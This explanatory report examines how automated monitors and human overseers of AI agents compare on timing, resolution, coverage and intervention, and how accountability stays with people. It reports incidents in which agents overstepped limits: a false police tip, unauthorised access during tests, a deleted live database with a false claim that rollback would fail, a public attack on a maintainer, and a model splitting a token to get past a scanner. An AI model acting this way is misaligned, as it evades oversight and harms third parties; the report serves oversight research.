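# Combining automated oversight of AI agents with human accountability

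## What oversight and accountability mean when AI agents act faster than people can follow

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, moving files or making payments. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts on its own, sometimes hundreds of times before anyone looks. Companies that use agents therefore increasingly rely on other software, often an AI model, to check what the agents do. Software can do much of the checking, but it cannot be held accountable for the results. When a payment goes to the wrong account, the auditor, the court and the unpaid supplier all want an explanation from a person or an organisation.

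### Agents, tool calls and monitors

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. In its example, a user gives the agent photos of receipts from a business trip, and the agent transcribes each one, identifies the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and files it in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause to ask whether it should look up the expense policy, then continue using what it finds.

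Filing one of those expenses is a tool call, a single action that an agent takes on an outside system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a reviewer would need to see to judge a tool call, including the operation, the address it goes to, the arguments (for a payment, the amount and the account number), the sources that influenced the request and the authority that the agent is using. Researchers often count tool calls to learn what agents are doing, because the calls are discrete and easy to log.

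An automated monitor is software that checks an agent's behaviour and may block, pause or report it. The monitor in the coding tool Cursor is a classifier that reviews an action the coding agent is about to take, sometimes inspects the user's files, and returns "allow" or "block". The company says only a small share of actions reach the classifier. A list of permitted commands and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where a command can do little damage) handle many of the others. Cursor's engineers also ran identical cases through the classifier repeatedly. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that the policy or the prompt was too vague. People still have to write and fix the policy that this kind of monitor applies.

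### The problem of speed

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The reviewer is usually also the person who wanted the task done, and so has to get work out of the agent while guarding against it. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The work is a position paper that relies on older research into automation and on developers' self-reports.

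Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give the agent more latitude. Its data cannot distinguish between these explanations and do not include any review that customers carry out elsewhere.

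*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as chains of actions grow longer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that an agent may present no identifiable decision to review, only a stream of micro-actions that are individually low-stakes but can have severe consequences when combined. Reviewing the stream continuously would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse when several agents and their subagents interact.

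*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, that proposed a code change to the Python library matplotlib. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the library's maintainers. According to the paper, the whole sequence happened too fast for any human oversight to intervene. The agent's operator then could not be identified for more than a week, so nobody could be held accountable during that time.

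Suppose a company has 50 agents that handle payments to its suppliers. The agents match invoices to orders, look up bank details and send money. Each makes 20 tool calls an hour, for a total of 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Most of these calls are harmless lookups. In a sample of almost a million real tool calls, Anthropic's classifier judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. The same share here would be eight calls an hour, though it would presumably be higher for agents that send money. One person could carefully review eight calls an hour, provided that something picked them out from the other 992.

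### What human oversight is

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, gives the most developed definition. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their professional judgement, an established criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure. A clerk who notices a wrong payment by chance is not performing oversight under this definition.

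The framework separates two layers. The task layer contains the work itself, which in the payments example means the agents, the invoices, any clerks who work with the agents and the company's payment rules. The oversight layer contains the people whose job is to watch that work, along with their tools and their own procedures. Gaube and colleagues call these tools, including automated monitors, oversight technology. They mark the technology as optional but not the people, so under their definition a monitor that runs without anyone overseeing the work is not human oversight, however well it performs.

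Within the oversight layer, Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds of work:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. An employee holds back one suspicious payment.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns, often over days or weeks, and changes the system. A manager sees that the agents keep paying duplicate invoices and has the matching procedure redesigned.
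- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer finds that the agents skip a required check on new suppliers and orders a correction.

Someone who spots a problem they cannot fix can pass it to another layer, as when the employee with the suspicious payment reports a recurring fault to the manager. Gaube and colleagues focus mainly on real-time oversight, but they concede that it may be infeasible for systems where many agents interact. For such systems, they point to guardrails that people put in place before deployment. If they are right, most of the human effort in overseeing the 50 payment agents belongs in the systemic and compliance layers, and the people working in real time should see only a few selected cases.

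*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control means operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, while oversight means either review after the fact or a function of management and governance. By these definitions, a payment cap in the software is control and a monthly audit is oversight. Control does not require a person to supervise in real time. A fuel injection pump, for example, works too quickly for anyone to supervise, and it is safe because engineers specified its limits beforehand. But this method depends on knowing all the relevant situations in advance, which is difficult for an agent with a broad task.

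The two papers use "oversight" differently. Gaube and colleagues count holding back a single payment as real-time oversight, while Manheim and Homewood count it as control, or at most as "active oversight" that triggers control. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the boundary can depend on where the system's edges are drawn. A quality inspector on a factory line, for example, may be overseeing the line or may be part of it. The most workable usage keeps "control" for the means of preventing or stopping an action, and "oversight" for the wider human activity of setting up, watching and correcting those means. On this usage, a monitor that blocks a payment exercises control, but whether anybody oversees the agents depends on what the people responsible for the monitor do.

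### In the loop and on the loop

People often use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by a person's causal role. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. A person is on the loop, like a switch, if the process runs by default and they can prevent or change its output.

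Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens if they do nothing. If a payment can't go out until an employee signs it, the employee is in the loop. If it goes out after ten minutes unless the employee vetoes it, the same employee looking at the same screen is on the loop.

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of on-the-loop supervision by when a person acts. In synchronous supervision, a person watches live and can step in before an output takes effect. In asynchronous supervision, a person reviews logs later and can change only future behaviour. In anticipatory supervision, a person sets limits on what the system may do before it runs, and revises them after seeing how it behaves. Baum and Laux think anticipatory supervision may remain workable for agents whose speed and scale make the other two modes unworkable.

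They also conclude, against common intuition, that being in the loop does not make someone an overseer. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is rubber-stamping and is just a component of the process. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and well enough placed to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled how much reduction is enough. By this definition, an employee who had to approve all 1,000 calls an hour would not be overseeing any of them.

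As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic reports that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more dangers, because the reasons for interrupting are mostly mundane. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

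### What accountability is, and why a monitor cannot bear it

The standard definition of accountability, which people now apply to AI systems, comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a way to establish whether European officials and agencies were accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, which is a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

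Bovens wrote "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still be very effective, and because public embarrassment can hurt as much as a penalty. But some consequence must be possible, or the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because a company can publish all its logs without any particular forum examining them. Control also differs from accountability, since an order or a budget can direct what people do without requiring them to justify anything.

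Suppose one of the payment agents pays a forged invoice and the monitor lets the payment through. The monitor has a record of the case and, if it runs on a language model, can also generate reasons for its verdict. But a record and reasons are only part of accountability. Nguyen and colleagues, who drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, identify two gaps. The first is that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system. As one engineering manager told them, "We cannot put an algorithm to jail." The second is that the system has no concept of punishment from which it could learn.

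The company can retrain the monitor or switch it off, which is useful and could count as a consequence. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) even makes updates to the AI the last step of its model of accountability, because the purpose is better behaviour in future. But accountability also works through anticipation. Bovens points out that officials who expect hard questions adjust their policies beforehand. A classifier does not become stricter because an audit is due next month, although the people who choose its settings might make it stricter.

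Nguyen and colleagues hold that better engineering cannot remove these gaps. That claim is better supported for present institutions than as a permanent truth. By their own account, institutions decide who counts as an accountable actor, and some legal scholars have proposed making AI systems liable. But a liable monitor with no money and no interests would have nothing to lose, so those holding it to account would soon turn to its owner. One of their interviewees compared this to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner, not the dog.

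In Kun's arrangement, too, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI. The monitor supplies evidence. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping, notes that on Bovens's model any record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. In the forged-invoice case, the log can show what the monitor received, what verdict it returned and when, but the company still has to explain why it chose that monitor, set it that way and let it decide alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organization answer for it.

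It is harder to say which person inside the company should answer. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Here, those involved include the model's developer, the team that configured the monitor and the employee on duty that afternoon. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or its head, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "nominal responsibility", in which the designated person has no real authority to intervene. Whether it is fair to blame the employee on duty depends largely on whether they had that authority.

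### Four variables for comparing overseers

A person can oversee an agent by approving its plan, confirming a single transaction, watching a live stream or investigating afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that these options differ in the information, delay and workload involved, and that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a call the agent makes later. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, names four components of effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has the right cues, notices them and reads them correctly, and then whether the overseer can act and has a feasible action to take.

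These lists overlap, but they mainly describe what a human overseer needs. Comparing a person with a piece of software takes questions that apply equally to both:

| Variable | Question | Typical automated monitor | Typical human overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When does the check happen, relative to the action and the harm? | Just before or during each action | Before the agent starts, at a few checkpoints, or afterwards |
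| Resolution | How large is the unit under judgement? | One tool call, with some context | A plan, a flagged case, a session or a month of results |
| Coverage | What share of behaviour, and of kinds of failure, does the check reach? | Most or all actions, but mainly the failures its policy describes | Few actions, but a wider range of concerns, including unfairness and bad goals |
| Intervention capacity | What can the overseer stop, change or undo, and in how many cases? | Blocks or pauses many actions within fixed rules | Handles few cases, but can override, redesign or withdraw the agent |

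None of the works above sets out these four variables together. This report uses them to organise the literature, which could also be divided in other ways. For example, knowledge comes first on Data & Society's list but has no row of its own here, and is instead reflected in how accurately an overseer judges.

The entries describe common arrangements, which a company can change. It can require a signature on every payment above a certain sum, so that a person reviews each of those payments before it is made. However, an employee who must sign more payments has less time to judge each one. The company can also run a monitor over a month of logs to look for patterns that no single payment would reveal.

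## Timing: whether a check comes before the harm

A company can review every payment its agents make and still lose money, if the reviews come after the money has gone. Whether a check comes early enough depends on four durations:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm becomes irreversible*

Detection starts when the agent acts and ends when the overseer, a person or a monitor, has a sign that something is wrong. Decision ends when the overseer has chosen a response, and action ends when that response has taken effect, for example when a bank has cancelled a transfer. The time available before the harm depends on what the agent did and on the system it did it to.

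Suppose one of the payment agents enters a payment to a forged account at 10 a.m., and the company sends all its payments in a single batch at 5 p.m. An employee sees the payment in a report at 2 p.m., spends half an hour phoning the supplier and cancels it almost two and a half hours before the batch goes out. If the company used instant transfers, the money would have left more than four hours before the employee tried to cancel. A slow check is good enough while people can still undo the action, but even an alarm raised two seconds after an instant transfer is too late to stop the payment.

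Some harm grows over time. When confidential files are exposed to the wrong people, each extra hour gives more of them a chance to look, and nobody can make them forget what they saw. A late check can then limit the damage but not prevent all of it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* ranks the settings in which agents work, from simulations that researchers can reset to shared social and physical environments where effects are hard to reverse. It calls for stronger controls toward the hard-to-reverse end. Timing is part of the reason, because a check has no deadline in a simulation that someone can restart.

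### Checks before, during and after the work

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery, divided the supervisor's job into planning a task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* applies this scheme to agents, with planning and teaching before the agent starts, monitoring and intervening while it works, and learning afterwards. People monitor poorly over long periods because their attention drifts and odd events start to look familiar. The paper therefore puts most of the human effort at the beginning and the end, and people step in during the work only when conditions set beforehand are met.

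Checks set up before an agent starts work come before any harm it could cause. For example, the company can cap payments at €5,000 or give its agents no access to the payroll account. But such constraints only work for failures that someone predicted. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) make this point in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, in reply to people who would rather constrain agents than monitor them, and add that monitoring is meant to catch the other failures.

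It also matters whether the limit is technical or only an instruction. *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題*, an article in the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, describes a test in which Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a web form without submitting it. The model submitted the form anyway, on the mistaken assumption that another confirmation screen would follow. A test environment with no connection to the real site would have prevented the submission regardless.

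A check during the work can be an alarm, which lets the agent continue while someone investigates, or a gate, which holds each call until the check has cleared it. Suppose a bad update corrupts the supplier records that all 50 payment agents use. Together the agents make 1,000 calls an hour, so if a monitor raises an alarm immediately and a person takes ten minutes to stop them, about 167 more calls go through. Anthropic found that 0.8% of calls across its customers were irreversible, and at that rate one or two of the 167 would be. If the fault affects only one agent, about three calls go through in the same ten minutes.

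A gate holds each call until it has been checked, so the check comes before any harm the call could cause, even if it takes an hour. The gate may still approve a bad payment by mistake.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose putting the gate inside the agent. Before each consequential action, the agent reads a set of rules and reasons about whether to proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person, so the check comes early enough to prevent harm. However, Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may reach different verdicts on the same question from one run to the next, and that hostile text can cause it to disregard a rule. The agent and its check would then fail together, which is a good reason not to make this check the only gate.

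Neither kind of live check does much to prevent harm that builds up across many harmless-looking steps. Each of 30 duplicate invoices may look fine on the day the company pays it. Someone has to look back over the record to catch that kind of failure.

Audits after the fact can sometimes prevent harm, although Bandara and colleagues say they offer accountability but not prevention. They cannot stop an instant transfer, but an audit at 4 p.m. can stop a payment that leaves at 5 p.m. An audit at any time can also prevent the next failure of the same kind if someone changes the system afterwards, which can take a long time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations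 a week, but the team used it to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. When they found a problem in the early weeks, the students had already read the answer, and the assistant could go on giving similar ones.

### How long automated checks take

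Small classifiers are fast. Meta's documentation for Llama Prompt Guard 2 (2025), a pair of models that look for malicious instructions hidden in text, gives times of about 92 milliseconds for the larger model and 19 for the smaller one to check 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, on a data-centre graphics chip. A large language model that reads a long history and reasons before giving a verdict usually needs seconds or more.

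Developers publish how much computation a check uses more readily than how long it takes, and readers can easily confuse the two. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in what a model writes, from 23% to about 1%. That figure doesn't measure delay, but the method does affect it. Anthropic now runs a light check on all traffic and reserves the slower, more intensive analysis for the small share that looks risky, so most requests never wait for it.

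A delay on each call matters more for agents that make calls more often. Each payment agent makes a call every three minutes, so a one-second gate would slow it by about half a per cent. A coding agent that makes a call every three seconds would lose a quarter of its output to the same gate. An automated gate is easily fast enough for the payments company, at least, and its error rate is the harder problem.

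### When nobody notices

The long delays in recent incidents came from slow detection. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m., the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

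According to the police department's statement, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic stopped the testing process when it discovered the tip.

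Checks at all three stages had failed by then. Before the test, according to ABC News, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but had not banned submitting forms in general. During the test, no check stopped the model from sending the form. Afterwards, the company reviewed transcripts from other tests first. According to ITmedia, the review began in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later covered tests on real websites.

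The tip did no known damage. It landed in the police site's spam and never reached the homicide investigators, though officials did not explain why. The only check that came in time was on the recipient's side, and it may have worked by luck. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That describes the outcome fairly but does not show that the checks were timely. A detective could have begun following up the false lead within a day or two. But Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip with a phone call the next morning, so even a daily review of the forms its models had submitted would probably have been fast enough.

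Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had a similar lag. Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed them for about three months, until Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The tests had run without the monitoring that Anthropic usually applies to models on general release.

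Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It immediately catches the failures it recognises, which previously took months to detect. But it probably would not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because that test was supposed to use the live web.

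In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta set off a chain of events that exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Mann first reported the incident in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it. Srikumar and Nguyen write that the agent exposed the data for two hours before anyone caught it. In ITPro's fuller account, *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an agent analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission, and an employee exposed the data for over two hours by following its advice. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled".

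The employee stood between the agent and the harm but did not work as a check, since they were trying to solve a problem and had no particular reason to treat the reply as risky. Reviewing the agent's forum posts before they were published would have come early enough, but the reviewer would have had to recognize that the advice was dangerous. Once the data was open, closing the access could end the exposure but could not undo what people had already read.

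### The argument that people are too slow

Many researchers conclude that people cannot oversee fast agents. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. To prevent a harm, an overseer must detect it, decide and act before it becomes irreversible.
2. Agents can do irreversible harm within seconds.
3. A person needs minutes to notice a problem, understand it and respond.
4. An agent's actions take effect at the agent's own pace.

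It follows that a person watching an agent work cannot prevent that kind of harm. The argument is valid, and the requirement to finish before the deadline is the timeliness condition, but the other premises need a closer look.

Some agent actions can do irreversible harm within seconds, but most cannot. Anthropic's 0.8% figure suggests that irreversible calls are rare, although the share is probably growing as agents do more in the world. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for editing files, running code or making transactions rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Yet the harm in the Philadelphia and Meta incidents was not especially fast. A person who took ten minutes to respond would have had plenty of time to withdraw the tip, and would have cut the data exposure from more than two hours to ten minutes. Both responses were late because nothing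 alerted a person earlier, not because people respond slowly.

The claim that people need minutes is harder to dispute than the claim about the agent's pace. Better alerts and clearer displays can save some of that time, but nobody can investigate a suspicious invoice in under a second. An agent's actions, however, take effect immediately only if the people who deploy it allow that. They could delay the actions with a gate, a daily batch or a waiting period.

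The conclusion also applies only to people who watch and intervene while the agent runs, not to someone who set a limit beforehand, such as a cap on payments. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* likewise objects to continuous review because it defeats the agent's purpose, not because it is impossible. How much of the agent's usefulness is lost then depends on how much a company needs to slow it down.

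### Slowing the system down

Financial markets have used software to pause trading during a crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes a large automated sale of stock-index futures at a time when buyers were running out. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in those futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and shortly afterwards they began to rise.

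The pause is good evidence that people can change the pace of a fast system. It does little to show that they can then keep up with it, since hardly anyone can work out what is happening in a market in five seconds. People had written the rule in advance, software detected the condition and applied the rule, and the pause gave buyers, many of them also automated, a moment to return. This is also a single case, and prices might have turned without the pause.

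Later circuit breakers allow time for human judgement. Under rules that US exchanges phased in from 2013, a share that stays at the edge of its permitted price band for 15 seconds stops trading for five minutes. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, software halts the whole market within moments, which gives people 15 minutes to think before trading resumes. The market stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% closes it until the next day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

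A company can copy this arrangement if all its agents' calls pass through one gateway, as all orders for those futures passed through one exchange. The payments company's software could freeze outgoing transfers whenever the hourly total doubles, and an employee could then find out why. A freeze would be much harder to impose on agents that work across the open web through other people's systems. It also helps only if the agents comply with it.

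Slowing only part of a system can itself cause harm. During the Flash Crash, many trading firms' software paused automatically when prices fell far enough, so that staff could assess the market before trading again. Some firms then withdrew altogether. The stock exchanges kept running with few buyers left, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, which they could do only because they had rules for it. A company using AI agents could face a similar problem if it froze payments while its purchasing agents kept placing orders.

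People also change their behaviour when they expect a halt. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days. The regulator suspended the rule and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before trading stops. Employees who know that a gate will hold their agent's work for an hour have a similar reason to bypass it.

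The most common drawback of checking calls before they run is lost work. A payment agent makes a call every three minutes. If each call had to wait ten minutes for a person, the agent would make fewer than five calls an hour instead of 20, and the company would need dozens of reviewers to keep even that pace. If only the irreversible calls had to wait, about eight an hour across all 50 agents, the agents would lose 80 minutes of working time out of 3,000, or less than 3%. Keeping the loss that small requires software that can identify the irreversible calls and hold them before they run.

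## Resolution: what unit of behaviour is judged

Resolution is the size of the unit that an overseer judges at one time. It can be one tool call, a plan, a whole session, the combined behaviour of several agents, or results over weeks. Even a careful overseer will miss a failure that does not show up in the unit they look at. For example, when software holds a payment for review, that payment alone may not reveal the problem.

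### What each unit shows and hides

An overseer who judges **a single tool call** sees exactly what is about to happen, such as €4,500 going to a particular account, but not what led up to it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step is routine, but together they may be a data leak.

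**A plan** shows the goal and the intended steps before work starts, when they are still easy to change. It does not show whether the agent will follow them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents. Several assumed the plan accurately represented the work and checked it instead of the code. One said of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had learned to be less hands-off, because an agent could make an important technical decision and then, hours later, a conflicting one.

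**A whole session** shows how the steps fit together, but some failures are invisible even there. Suppose a customer asks an assistant for the delivery address on file, and the assistant gives another customer's address. The transcript looks the same as a correct one. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, derives a limit for any monitor that reads only one such record:

*balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV*

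Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor catches and the share of clean sessions that it lets through. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the records of leaking and clean sessions look, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). At 0, no monitor can do better than chance without more information. One way to get more is to rerun the request with the other customer's data changed and see whether the answer changes. When Xu told models to imagine that second run, they scored 50.4%. With a real second run and a rule for comparing the two runs, they scored 90.0%.

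**Several agents together** can cause a failure that doesn't appear in any single agent's record. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where one agent advises on deals and another trades, with a barrier to stop confidential information from passing between them. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Both act within their permissions, but the exchange can combine information that the bank must keep apart. A reviewer would need to see both agents' records to notice this.

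**Results over weeks** show patterns such as the duplicate invoices, but only after the company has paid some of them. Averages can also hide what happened to any one supplier.

### The Secretary Agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* illustrates the dilemma with a "Secretary Agent" that sorts a professor's messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot, a marginal topic or an unfamiliar person. But students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators, so the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision. The professor cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, but she could not see it from any single refusal. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen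 people. Each had a plausible reason to see it, but together the copies circulate more widely than her confidentiality rules allow.

If the professor approves every item, she is doing the secretary's work again. If she looks only at the overall pattern, she finds the problem after students have missed their supervision.

Totals can also hide how the agent treats a single student. Suppose the agent declines 30 of 200 meeting requests in a month, which seems unremarkable. Those 30 could include all five requests that one student made. A breakdown by group might not show this either, if the other students in the same group got their meetings.

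The student knows about the refusals. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that people affected by an agent may never have delegated anything to it, and argues that they need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. In this case, the complaint channel would have to bypass the agent, which might otherwise sort the complaint as low priority.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes reviewing behaviour at several scales. The agent flags some actions during a session, the professor reviews finished work at regular intervals, and less often she examines patterns across many sessions. She also writes down her commitments beforehand so that she can compare the patterns with them. This shortens the delay but does not remove it. The paper acknowledges that she may discover how much mentoring matters to her only when she sees the pattern of refusals, after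 some students have already been harmed.

### When steps add up to damage

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage accumulates over a long task. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for reversible edits. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merged them back, which should have restored the original ledger. The three best models had preserved 94% to 97% of the content after two edits, but only about 75% on average after 20.

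Checking the first few edits gave little warning of the later drop in scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

However, Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so a good check on each edit could have caught many of them. The damage grew because nobody was checking. Only problems like the professor's require judging a larger unit of behaviour, because each refusal in her case would pass close inspection.

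In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, recovered the data himself, although the agent's output had stated that a rollback would not work.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes the failure to a gap between levels. Lemkin authorised a task, the agent chose individual operations that each seemed plausible, and the harm appeared in the outcome. The system never checked whether the whole sequence was what Lemkin had meant to authorise. Huang adds that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not specify the level at which people must exercise it.

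The Replit incident only partly supports this argument. Deleting a live database during a freeze is harmful on its own, and blocking that one command would have prevented it. One of Replit's fixes, automatically separating test databases from live ones, works at the level of single operations. According to Huang, the agent created 4,000 fake user records after the deletion. Judging a larger unit of behaviour would have helped more with these records, because they can look like ordinary test data to someone who does not know what came before them.

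OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer case. During internal use, a model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program reassemble them as it ran, so the scanner never encountered a complete token. Anyone reading the whole session would have found this easily, because the model told the user in its comments that it was trying to get around the scanner.

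OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the missed failures to be low-severity.

### How a rule can apply to a path

A check can take earlier steps into account and still act before the harm. Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps an agent has taken its path, and they define a rule as a function with four inputs:

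*π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1*

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path so far, *s* is its proposed next action, and *Σ* is a shared record of relevant facts about all the agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a simple version that ignores *P* and *Σ* and considers only the agent's identity and the kind of action proposed.

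Suppose the payments company adopts a rule that its agents may not pay any one supplier more than €20,000 in 30 days without a person's approval. They have already paid one supplier four invoices of €4,500 each, and a fifth invoice for the same amount arrives. The check works as follows:

1. An agent proposes the payment, and the software holds it.
2. The software looks up the supplier's running total, which is €18,000. It updates this figure after every payment, so it doesn't have to reread the logs.
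3. It adds the proposed payment and gets €22,500. This is over the limit, so the rule returns 1.
4. The software combines this result with those of any other rules and decides whether to let the payment through, pause it or block it. Here it pauses the payment and shows all five invoices to an employee.
5. If the employee approves, the software releases the payment, updates the total and logs the decision.

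A check applied to each payment separately can't enforce this rule, because the first and fifth payments can have the same amount and go to the same account. The check must either allow both, which breaks the limit, or block both, which stops a legitimate payment. The company's existing €5,000 cap doesn't help, because all five payments are below it. Since any of the 50 agents might pay the supplier, the total has to be kept in the shared record, not in one agent's history.

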